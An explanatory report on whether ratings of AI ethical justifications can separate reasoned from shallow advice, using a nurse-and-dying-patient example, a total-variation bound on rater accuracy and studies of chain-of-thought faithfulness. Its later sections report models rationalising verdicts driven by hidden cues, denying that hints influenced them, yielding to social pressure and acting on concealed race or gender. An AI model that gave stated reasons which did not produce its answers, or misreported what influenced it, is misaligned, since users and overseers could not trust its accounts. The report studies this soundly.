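# Can expert ratings tell reasoned from shallow ethical justification in AI systems?

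## What makes an ethical justification shallow?

Researchers sometimes evaluate AI systems by rating their ethical justifications. They put a moral question to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people grade the reasons it gives. The raters may be members of the public or experts, meaning people with advanced training or professional practice in ethics, although the criteria for expertise vary between studies. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical abilities of language models. In 33 of them, researchers asked the models for justifications. In 27, they assessed the quality of the reasoning, and nearly all of those 27 relied on human judgement.

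Evaluators often give AI moral advice good grades. In a study that Scientific American described, 900 evaluators rated moral advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as "more moral" than a professional ethicist's. This result does not prove that the model reasons well about ethics, because the evaluators graded only the text. A text can contain good reasoning that did not produce the answer.

### Three answers for a nurse

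A man dying in hospital asks his nurse directly what his prognosis is, but his daughter has already privately asked her not to tell him. The nurse asks for advice and receives three written replies.

Text A says that the patient's autonomy matters, that kindness to a frightened man matters, and that honesty maintains trust between patients and staff. It concludes that the nurse should look for a balance.

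Text B recommends telling the patient his prognosis, because it concerns his own life and he has asked for it in plain words. He may want to settle a debt or see his brother while he still can. The daughter's wish comes from love, and she may be right that the news will hurt him. That is a reason to tell him gently, perhaps with her in the room, but not a reason for silence unless he has shown that he would rather not know.

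The verdict is the answer to the moral question, here "tell the patient", and the justification is the set of reasons the author states for it. Text A hardly has a verdict. The three values conflict in this case, which is why the nurse asked. The text neither ranks them nor identifies the facts that give one of them more weight, so "balance" is compatible with telling the father everything, nothing or half. A visible defect is a flaw like this one, which a careful reader can find without knowing anything about who wrote the text.

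Text C reads like Text B. Its author cites the father's direct question, gives it the same weight and reaches the same verdict in the same tone. But this author favours disclosure whatever the patient says, and would have recommended it just as fluently if the father had asked not to be told. Text C presents good reasons, and treats the father's question as decisive, but hides the fact that these reasons did not produce the verdict. People write such texts too. A hospital lawyer who always advises disclosure to lower the hospital's legal risk, but has learned to justify it in terms of patient autonomy, would write something very like Text C.

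Rereading an answer will not show that an adviser is arguing like a lawyer, but asking a second question might. Researchers use matched cases, two versions of a scenario that differ in only one fact, to test whether an adviser is value-sensitive, meaning that its verdicts and reasons change with morally relevant facts but not with irrelevant ones. For example, the advice should change if the father says he does not want to know, but not if he moves to a bed by the window.

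### Reasoning, verdict and prose

If Text B describes how its author reached the verdict, the reasoning is philosophically motivated, meaning that moral considerations, and the weights the author gives them, lead to the verdict. Psychologists use a confusingly similar term, "motivated reasoning", for arguing towards a conclusion that one already wants. The lawyer's memo is motivated reasoning in this second sense, and therefore not philosophically motivated.

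*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more detailed account of moral reasoning, which it divides into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending a reasonable action that fits the weighing. In the nurse's case, one relevant fact is that the father asked. The corresponding consideration is his claim to know about his own death, which is weighed against the distress his daughter fears. Text A has a competent list of considerations but no weighing, so its recommendation doesn't follow from anything. Texts B and C show all four steps.

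Whether a justification is shallow doesn't depend on whether its verdict is right. Suppose a fourth adviser argues for silence. She takes the father's question seriously, cites his earlier panic at bad news, considers whether he could still settle his affairs without a prognosis, and concludes that the risk of despair outweighs his claim to know. Many ethicists would reject that verdict, and she may have overrated the danger, but she has still reasoned about the right things. Someone who always votes for disclosure out of habit reaches the better verdict without reasoning at all. Snoswell and colleagues add that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, which makes any answer key doubtful. If a rater marks down every text whose verdict she dislikes, her ratings measure how far the texts agree with her.

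Clumsy writing can mislead in the other direction, by hiding good ethical judgment. A nurse with thirty years on the ward might write a paragraph much like Text A if asked for her view, even though at the bedside she tells the patients who ask and holds back with those who change the subject. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, the disposition to act as the reasons require, and notes that each can occur without the other. The nurse's paragraph is poor advice for a colleague, and a low mark for it would be fair, but the mark would be a bad guide to how she treats patients.

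A well-written justification can still be shallow. Snoswell and colleagues warn against accepting "appealing verbiage" that merely resembles the arguments a person might give. They ask for justifications that are both high-quality and veridical, meaning that the stated reasons actually grounded the verdict. On their account, a justification has value only if its author would treat the same considerations as binding in similar situations.

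### How researchers collect ratings

The simplest method is a scale. Raters read one text at a time and score how moral, thoughtful or trustworthy it seems, say from 1 to 7. Scales are easy to use and suit large groups, but one rater's 5 may be another's 3, and the labels are vague. A rater could reasonably give Text A a high score for "thoughtfulness" because its tone is calm.

Pairwise choice avoids the problem of private scales because the rater sees two texts side by side and picks the better one. Lazar's group used this method in an early study with blind ratings, meaning that the judges did not know whether a person or a machine had written each response. In a related design, the moral Turing test, blinded judges try to tell machine answers from human ones or say which are more ethical. Snoswell and colleagues found this design in 7 of the 69 papers they examined. A judge in a pairwise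 study can only choose at random between Texts B and C.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria, which a rater marks as met or not met. MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for testing language models, uses this method. According to Zhu and Lazar, professional philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma and weighted each one by importance. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, then decides whether the response meets each criterion. The response's score is the weighted total.

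A text's score depends a lot on how the philosophers word the criteria. Text A earns a point for "Mentions the patient's autonomy" but not for "Explains why the father's request outweighs the daughter's wish, or the reverse". When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the MoReBench criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, although the responses had not changed. So the original scores partly reflected how the criteria were worded.

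### Agreement and validity

Researchers usually check ratings by asking how far raters give the same score to the same text. This is inter-rater agreement. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who call nearly everything "good" will coincide most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two ethicists sort ten texts into "reasoned" and "shallow". Each calls eight texts reasoned, and they agree on eight of the ten. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the texts. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

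Even a kappa of 1 doesn't tell us what the raters agree about. Suppose both ethicists rate ten new texts, five long and five short, and without noticing it call the long ones reasoned and the short ones shallow. They agree every time, so kappa is 1. A third person then marks the texts in which the author actually weighs one consideration against another, and finds two among the long texts and three among the short. The ethicists' labels match hers on only four of the ten texts, the two long ones with weighing and the two short ones without. We would expect five matches by chance, so kappa between the ethicists' labels and the quality they meant to judge is −0.2.

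The ethicists lack scores with construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named for. Lazar writes that his group came to doubt raters' choices between pairs of texts because irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway those choices. He proposes breaking "good moral reasoning" into parts before measuring it. For a single case, he looks for sensitivity to the morally relevant features, a link from those features to reasons, and a cogent argument from the reasons to a sensible conclusion.

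Validity also depends on how the score is used. Suppose careful raters place Texts B and C level and Text A well below them. Their ratings measure very well how much good reasoning each text contains, but they don't measure whether its author responds to what the patient wants, since the lawyer ties for first place. The raters would not be at fault if a reader mistook this ranking of texts for a ranking of advisers. To guard against that mistake, researchers would need evidence on faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons report what actually determined the output. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that investigated whether the models' verdicts were actually based on the justifications they gave.

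### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating moral competence in language models. Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explained its central distinction to the university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May said. Texts B and C are equally good as moral performances, but only B's writer has shown moral competence.

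Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the terms "competence" and "performance" to Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Chomsky called a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language competence, and the use of that knowledge performance. A tired speaker, for example, may garble a sentence whose grammar she knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the general lesson that a single success or failure does not show whether a capacity is present. A model may fail a test of whether it can track another person's false belief only because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers suggest that it has this ability.

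Freire and colleagues observe that we ordinarily explain a person's performance by their competence. If a student writes Text B in an examination hall, the most likely explanation is that she understands the case. This inference is usually safe for people but not for language models because, as Freire and colleagues note, it is hard to assess whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Textbooks and ethics courses are full of conflicts between a patient's request and a family's wish for silence, so a model could assemble Text B from many earlier versions of it. Readers also find it hard to resist the impression that a mind produced the text. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive human-like mentality in patterns of language, much as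 people see faces in clouds.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) restates the facsimile problem, emphasizing that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable underlying commitments. One version of the problem can apply to a model when the other doesn't. A model that has absorbed one textbook answer could repeat it very stably, whatever the patient had asked for, and the lawyer's commitment to disclosure is just as stable. Copying is thus one of several sources of hidden defects. Another is a fixed policy with reasons added afterwards, which requires no copying.

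May cautioned in UAB Reporter that people who speak of "moral expertise" in AI are assuming a capacity for which no tests yet exist. The roadmap proposes tests that use new scenarios and controlled changes to old ones. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but he allows that future ones might.

Researchers define moral competence in different ways. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, a standard that the lawyer meets whenever the patient happens to want the truth. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses an older, psychological definition, the ability to deliberate consistently about ethical problems in terms of Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, and measures it with a questionnaire by Georg Lind. According to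 MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks also define it differently and so lead to different conclusions about the models. This report uses Haas and colleagues' definition. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral competence from moral agency, which involves acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility, and from moral status, which concerns whether an entity can itself be harmed. A system could be morally competent without being conscious or blameworthy.

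### Is competence anything more than reliable performance?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is a real difference between reasoned and shallow justification. If a system gave appropriate advice in every case, it is not obvious what it would still lack. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that moral competence should be redefined functionally, as reliable behaviour, because older definitions require inner capacities that language models lack. On this view, justification becomes a standard of performance that the public can assess. Rapaport (2026) defends a similar view of intelligence, which he credits to Alan Turing, that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a system to have it. In *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Moore and Gottlieb record similar doubts from students. One asked when a convincing simulation of moral reasoning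 becomes distinguishable from competence, and another wondered whether humans would meet the same standard.

A common reply is that imitation differs from the real thing even when the output is the same. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness in court with a recording of testimony. Both can produce identical words, but only the witness is answerable to the norms of truthful testimony that the words express. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because a recording can't answer an unexpected question from counsel. The witness and the recording differ, at least in large part, in what each would do if the questioning changed, which is a difference in behaviour. The paper in effect relies on this when it argues that the resemblance between models and agents breaks down in novel contexts and under adversarial pressure.

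The dispute then depends on which cases performance has to be reliable across. If only the cases that happen to come up count, the lawyer is a reliable adviser on any ward where patients ask for the truth. He is unreliable if the range also includes cases that might have come up with the relevant facts changed, and he then fails the behavioural definition as well as that of Haas and colleagues. Libert and colleagues show that a demanding standard can be built from behaviour alone. They require a system's verdicts to hold steady when only the wording changes, not to switch back and forth as the stakes rise, and not to be close to coin flips. The system must also never pick an option when everyone affected prefers another and every relevant authority permits that other option. The lawyer would meet most of these conditions simply by being rigid, but he would fail the last one in the version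 where father and daughter both want silence and the hospital allows it. None of the nine frontier models that Libert and colleagues tested met all the conditions across three simulated deployments.

Behavioural evidence can also count in a system's favour. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that if we can determine when an AI system is not acting from a given reason, we can presumably determine when it is. *Agency and Architectural Limits*, however, argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all, so no record of well-chosen answers would persuade defenders of that view. May's formula is less demanding. He says competence requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, and a functionalist could accept that as a description of how the system behaves when those reasons change. Both sides would then want to know what Text C's author recommends when the father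 asks not to be told, but a rater who has only the original text must judge without that answer.

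## Can a justification show what produced the verdict?

Texts B and C give the nurse the same advice for the same reasons, but in Text C those reasons did not produce the verdict. A rater can't find this defect by reading more carefully. She can only guess, and there is a mathematical limit on how often she can guess right.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains the limit for the related problem of telling from a finished essay whether a person or a machine wrote it. His argument applies to any two sources of text, including two kinds of adviser.

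### The best possible rater

Suppose half of all advisers are value-sensitive and half are shallow, and a rater must tell from a single text which kind wrote it. Let V(x) be the probability that a value-sensitive adviser writes the text x, and S(x) the probability that a shallow one does. To find the limit on her accuracy, assume the rater knows both probabilities for every text. Her best strategy is then to name the kind of adviser more likely to write the text she sees.

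For any text x, the probability that she receives it and guesses correctly is half the larger of V(x) and S(x). Adding this up over all possible texts gives her accuracy:

best accuracy = 1/2 × Σ max{V(x), S(x)}

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since V and S each add up to 1 over all texts, the formula becomes:

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2, where TV = 1/2 × Σ |V(x) − S(x)|

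TV is the total variation distance, a measure of how differently the two kinds of adviser write. It ranges from 0, when both kinds produce each text equally often and the rater can do no better than guess, to 1, when no text could come from both and she is always right.

For example, suppose value-sensitive advisers write a careful text 80% of the time and shallow advisers 60% of the time. Suppose also that careful texts from the two groups are alike, and so are careless ones. The table shows what happens when 100 advisers of each kind write one text each.

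| | Careful texts | Careless texts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 value-sensitive advisers | 80 | 20 |
| 100 shallow advisers | 60 | 40 |
| Best guess | value-sensitive | shallow |
| Correct guesses | 80 | 40 |

The rater is right about 120 of the 200 texts, or 60%. The formula gives the same accuracy, because the total variation distance (TV) is 1/2 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, and 1/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.6.

Expertise can help a rater reach this limit but not exceed it. A novice who can't tell careful texts from careless ones will do no better than chance, while an ethicist may reach 60%. If careful texts from the two groups differed in some subtle way, TV would be higher, and an ethicist who noticed the difference could score above 60%. But even if she used every difference, she could not separate the groups where their texts overlap, because, as Schnell points out, no classification method can recover information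 that the text does not contain.

The same limit applies to rating scales. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses a general form of the result: if a score from 0 to 1 depends only on the text, its averages for the two sources differ by at most TV. On a scale from 1 to 7, a TV of 0.2 therefore allows an average difference of at most 1.2 points between value-sensitive and shallow advisers. Adding raters makes the average steadier but doesn't raise this limit, because a panel's average still depends only on the text.

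Accuracy in pairwise choice has a similar upper limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives an upper bound on a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random text from one source above a random text from the other. A rater has the same task when she sees one text from each kind of adviser and must pick out the value-sensitive one. If TV is below 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC below 0.7.

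### Base rates

The 60% figure assumes that the two kinds of adviser are equally common. If only 100 advisers in 1,000 are value-sensitive, they will write 80 careful texts while the 900 shallow advisers write 540. Only 13% of the careful texts then come from value-sensitive advisers. The rater's best strategy is to answer "shallow" every time, which makes her right 90% of the time without reading the texts. High accuracy in a study therefore doesn't prove that the raters detected anything, unless the researchers also report how common each kind of author was.

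Schnell gives a similar example for AI detectors. If only 1% of essays come from a machine, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of machine essays will still be wrong about roughly five in six of the essays it flags. Nobody knows the corresponding base rate for moral advice, because there is no accepted test of which AI systems are value-sensitive.

### What the limit leaves open

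None of this limits what raters can learn about the text itself. Whether Text A weighs its three values against each other depends only on its words, so a careful reader can in principle always judge this correctly. Raters may still miss visible defects or disagree about them, but the cause will be haste, vague instructions or poor training, which researchers can address.

The formula also doesn't determine how large TV is. Some shallow advisers are easy to recognise, such as a program that pastes the same paragraph about autonomy into every reply. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from one standardised test and separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. A shallow adviser who writes as well as a value-sensitive one is harder to recognise. When the father has asked for the truth, the advisers who wrote Texts B and C might produce the same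 range of texts, and TV would then be zero.

Raters can also read too much into a real difference. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had enriched the vocabulary. At least part of the problem was that the detectors responded to predictable wording, which is typical of machine text but also of people writing carefully in a second language. An ethicist who treats explicit weighing as a sign of value-sensitivity could make the same mistake, because a shallow adviser can learn to write that way.

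All these limits apply to a single text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance between sets of samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. Asking several questions can therefore reveal a difference that is hard to detect from one answer.

### Stated reasons and actual causes in language models

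Language models write from beginning to end, so later text in a response can't have caused earlier text. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model for a series of reasoning steps, then a moral judgement, and then a brief justification. The justification therefore can't have produced the judgement. The reasoning steps could have, but so could internal processing that the model never put into words.

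Researchers therefore pay most attention to the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A common test is to add a detail to the prompt that should not affect the answer, see whether it does, and check whether the trace mentions it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can use such traces to rationalise answers that come from superficial cues in the prompt.

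The most detailed evidence on moral choices comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old people. They asked each question without a hint, with a hint favouring one group, and with a matching hint favouring the other. Some hints expressed the user's preference, and others claimed that a thoughtful AI assistant would favour the group. On average, a hint shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the questions without hints. In 17.7% of the statistically significant shifts, the model moved away from the group that the hint favoured.

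The team then asked two of the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78% of the 5,200 answers from conditions in which hints had backfired, the model correctly identified the hint and said it had made no difference.

Blandfort and colleagues know that hints changed the overall rates, but not which individual choices they changed, so their results don't show that 78% of the answers were false. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the young group 57% of the time without a hint, and 70% of the time when the user said they would prefer to save the old. The hint may have changed only about 13 choices in every 100, in which case a denial could have been true in the other 87.

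Another comparison in their data is harder to explain away. On questions about social stereotypes, GPT-5.2 reported that the hint had influenced it in 79% of trials where hints worked as intended, but in only 25% of trials where they backfired. Unless the backfiring hints had much weaker effects, these reports seem to reflect a general expectation about how hints work rather than what the hint did in that condition. The gap was smaller on questions about whom to save, at 31% against 17%.

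The results may not apply to other models. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, produced 5,100 of the 5,200 answers. The other 100 came from DeepSeek V3.2, and 92 of those included an admission that the model had been pushed the wrong way. The researchers also used a language model to sort the answers and did not formally measure its accuracy.

Some of the reasoning traces in the same study may well be faithful. When models with reasoning switched on moved away from a hint about whom to save, they often wrote that following it would be unfair or discriminatory, which would explain the shift. On the stereotype questions, however, DeepSeek gave principled resistance as the main reason in only about 5% of its 196 backfire traces. Most commonly, in about a third of the traces, it noted the hint and then moved the other way without saying why.

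Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, examined models' reasoning traces when they gave in to pressure. They asked nine models moral questions with two possible answers, then repeated the questions with a claim, unsupported by any argument, that experts or most people favoured one answer. They then classified 250 traces in which a model had abandoned the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. In 16% of them, the trace supported the original answer but the model gave the other one, a mismatch that a reader could spot. In 81.6%, the pressure had entered the reasoning itself, so the trace led to the new answer without that mismatch.

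Some of those 81.6% may be faithful. Kim and Flanigan's category covers any trace in which the pressure contaminates the reasoning, and a trace in which the model openly defers to the experts does show what caused its answer. A bigger weakness of the study is that, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is about chance, so the labels "correct" and "incorrect" mean little here. The models were also fairly old, and GPT-4o was the strongest. The study still shows that asking for step-by-step reasoning gave no protection. On average, misleading pressure overturned 51% of correct moral answers when the models were asked for such reasoning, compared with 37% when they were not.

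A verdict can even depend on something that no adviser would list as a reason. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models dilemmas about a person whose race and gender were either stated outright or hidden in a logic puzzle. When the models had to work out the person's identity, they turned against that person's interests 4.4 percentage points more often on average, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The shift persisted when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles, although a few models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction. The researchers did not examine the models' justifications, but a model that treats people more fairly when the prompt names their race would presumably explain both decisions in terms of fairness, need or consequences.

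Some researchers still infer causes from traces. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) looks at models that hold people responsible for their own behaviour, yet choose at random when allocating healthcare. In their traces, the models acknowledge the responsibility and defend the random choice as fair. The paper takes this as support for "a reasoned normative stance rather than a post-training reflex". But a model that had learned in training to randomise would probably write about fairness too. If both kinds of model would write such a trace equally often, the trace is not evidence for either explanation. The paper does warn that its keyword-based method of classifying traces is coarse.

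Models also reason unfaithfully when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this on standard benchmarks, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that some models facing moral dilemmas choose actions that don't fit their stated justifications. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, though not completely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar result for three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, but that study used only hints that invite flattery, on a single test of general knowledge. Neither result shows whether moral justifications have become more faithful.

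### Moral concepts inside the model

Most of these tests compare one output with another. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* mentions Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Other researchers have therefore looked at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

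In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of 14 models as they read short scenarios about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To isolate care, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about care. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. They then pushed a model's activations along that direction as it answered a moral questionnaire, and its answers shifted towards care, roughly in proportion to the strength of the push. The method worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. The directions were already present in models trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions.

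Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do more than mimic moral language. They changed something inside the model and watched the answer change with it, which is evidence that no rating of a text can provide. But a concept can be able to affect a model's answers without having decided a particular case. The hospital lawyer understands patient autonomy, and he needs that concept to write his memos. To find out whether a model resembles him, researchers would have to know which concepts influenced the verdict and which only influenced the wording of the justification. The questionnaire ratings don't separate the two.

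Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used a similar method in *Value Entanglement* to find a cause that a reader would not suspect. They asked models to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to +10. One small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about paying for clean water projects. Human raters kept grammar and morality apart. When the researchers found the direction for morality in the model's activations and reversed it, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones, which suggests that moral content had been interfering with them.

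Cho and colleagues did not ask the model to explain its grammar ratings. If it had attributed them to the syntax, the explanation would have sounded reasonable but been at least partly wrong, and only the intervention would have revealed this. The same approach might eventually show whether the father's request produced the recommendation to tell him. It is still rough, because its effect varied between layers of the network and removing the direction instead of reversing it gave unreliable results. Outside researchers can't use the method on models whose activations the developer keeps private. Neither team tested it on a verdict together with its written justification.

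### After-the-fact justification in people

Long before language models existed, psychologists found a gap between the reasons people give for their behaviour and its actual causes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the cause directly. This would also be a natural explanation for GPT-5.2's answers about hints, although similar answers do not prove a similar mechanism.

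Jonathan Haidt applied the idea to morality in his 2001 article *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argued that a moral judgement usually begins as a quick intuition and the reasons come afterwards. He compared the person giving reasons to a lawyer defending a client. Haidt thought reasoning could still change a verdict, because other people's arguments often trigger new intuitions and someone can occasionally reason their way to a conclusion against their first reaction. He suggested that reasoning against a first reaction in this way might be common only among philosophers, because of their training.

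In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg got people to defend moral positions they had not taken. They gave 160 people a survey of moral statements on a clipboard. After the participants had marked their answers, the researchers used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements. When asked to explain their views, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

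Someone who heard only one of these arguments would have had no reason to doubt it. The experiment shows that people can produce a coherent moral argument on demand for a position they didn't arrive at themselves. It doesn't show that the participants had no real moral views, since 31% noticed both changes, and the original answers may have rested on good reasons. For a rater, this means that reasoned and shallow processes can produce similar justifications in human writing too.

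### Is a good argument evidence of competence?

A long, original argument that fits the case is evidence of moral competence only if an adviser without that competence would be less likely to produce it. Suppose that value-sensitive advisers write an argument that good in 30% of cases, while a program that fills in a template might do so in 1%. The argument then favours the value-sensitive adviser over the template by 30 to 1. But the hospital lawyer may also write one in 30% of cases, and then the argument doesn't help distinguish him from a value-sensitive adviser.

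A good argument can be strong evidence of ability, or what Lazar calls analytical competence. If the case is truly new, a good argument also makes it less likely that the author copied a textbook answer. But the lawyer has the ability and uses it to defend a verdict he would have given anyway. An original argument doesn't make this less likely, because a skilled advocate can find one for almost any client.

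Longer justifications don't necessarily show what produced the verdict either. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible classifier worse, but it need not make it better. If the lawyer and a value-sensitive adviser would continue Text B in the same way, a rater could read ten more pages and learn nothing about which of them wrote it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) tested whether AI agents depend on their own written reasoning. In one case, it forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate, and the agent's final answer was still almost identical to its original one. Ignoring a false premise is sensible, but it means that the written steps did not determine the answer. Longer traces did not generally have more influence on the answer. On general-knowledge questions, answers that followed longer traces tended to be less affected by the altered premise.

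The reply is more convincing when an author could not have found the answer without the written steps. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so a page of correct working is good evidence of how they got the result. The nurse's question has two obvious answers, though, and an adviser can settle on one before writing. An adviser would depend more on written reasoning to solve a moral problem with many interacting facts, where most quick answers fail. Even then, an adviser with a fixed policy might need the steps only to make its preferred answer look acceptable.

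### Does the doubt condemn human ethicists?

To some extent, an ethicist's good argument reveals as little about its author as a model's does. The formula for the best possible rater isn't specific to machines, and the experiments by Nisbett, Hall and their colleagues were on people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and ten language models claimed to hold with the choices they made in real-life dilemmas. The correlation was weak for both, at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models. It would be unfair to require proof of what caused a model's verdict but accept an ethicist's account of her own without it.

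A fair standard can still lead to different conclusions about the two, because readers usually know more about the ethicist than one text tells them. Her colleagues may have watched her answer objections for years, change her mind when a fact changed, and reach conclusions she did not like. If this record makes them 90% confident that she is value-sensitive, then with the figures from the earlier example, a careful text raises their confidence to 92%. For an unknown author who started at 50%, the same text raises it only to 57%. The text is equally weak evidence in both cases, and confidence in the ethicist comes almost entirely from her record.

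The 90% starting figure may be too high for an ethicist. Haidt only suggested that philosophers might be an exception, and training in argument could also make someone better at defending what she already believed. A high starting figure could be justified for a model if researchers tested it on enough cases, but one well-written answer is not enough to justify it for either the model or the ethicist.

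The doubt also matters less when nobody needs to rely on the author. A referee for a philosophy journal judges whether an argument is sound, which doesn't depend on why the author came to believe the conclusion. The nurse can read Text C in the same way. Its reasons for telling this father the truth are good, and she can check them against what she knows about him. But she would be wrong to trust its author with the next patient, who may have asked not to be told.

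## What do ordinary readers prefer when the author is hidden?

Most people who ask a language model for moral advice have no training in ethics. Several research groups gave such readers moral texts written by people and by models, without saying which was which, and the readers often preferred the models' texts.

The meaning of this result depends on what the researchers asked. Suppose the nurse's colleagues read Texts A and B without knowing who wrote them. Asking which advice they would rather have measures preference. Asking how thoughtful or trustworthy each text seems measures perceived quality, and asking which one a machine wrote measures recognition of the source. None of these questions measures the quality of the reasoning. A colleague might prefer Text A because it is gentle, find Text B more intelligent, and guess from Text A's tidy list of values that a machine wrote it. The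 same colleague might not notice that Text A never weighs those values.

### The Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a Moral Turing Test, which limits the questions to morality. As Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person, because the judge could then tell them apart. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

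The comparative version uses the judge's opinion as the standard. If most judges believe that families should decide what a dying patient hears, a machine can pass by recommending silence, even if its argument is poor.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that an imitation test is open to deception and lets inadequate reasoning pass. They prefer verification, in which engineers design a system to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions. Verification would expose an adviser like the hospital lawyer, since anyone could look up his rule in favour of disclosure. But it is hard to apply to a language model, which doesn't store its norms in a form that people can simply read. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and again in 2025.

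The readers in the studies below saw only finished texts and, unlike the judge in Turing's test, could not ask follow-up questions, so they had little chance of finding a hidden defect.

### GPT-4 against university students

Aharoni and colleagues recruited a representative sample of US adults. They analyzed responses from the 286 people who remained after exclusions, although their abstract gives the number as 299. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, one passage was by GPT-4 and the other was by a student in an introductory philosophy course.

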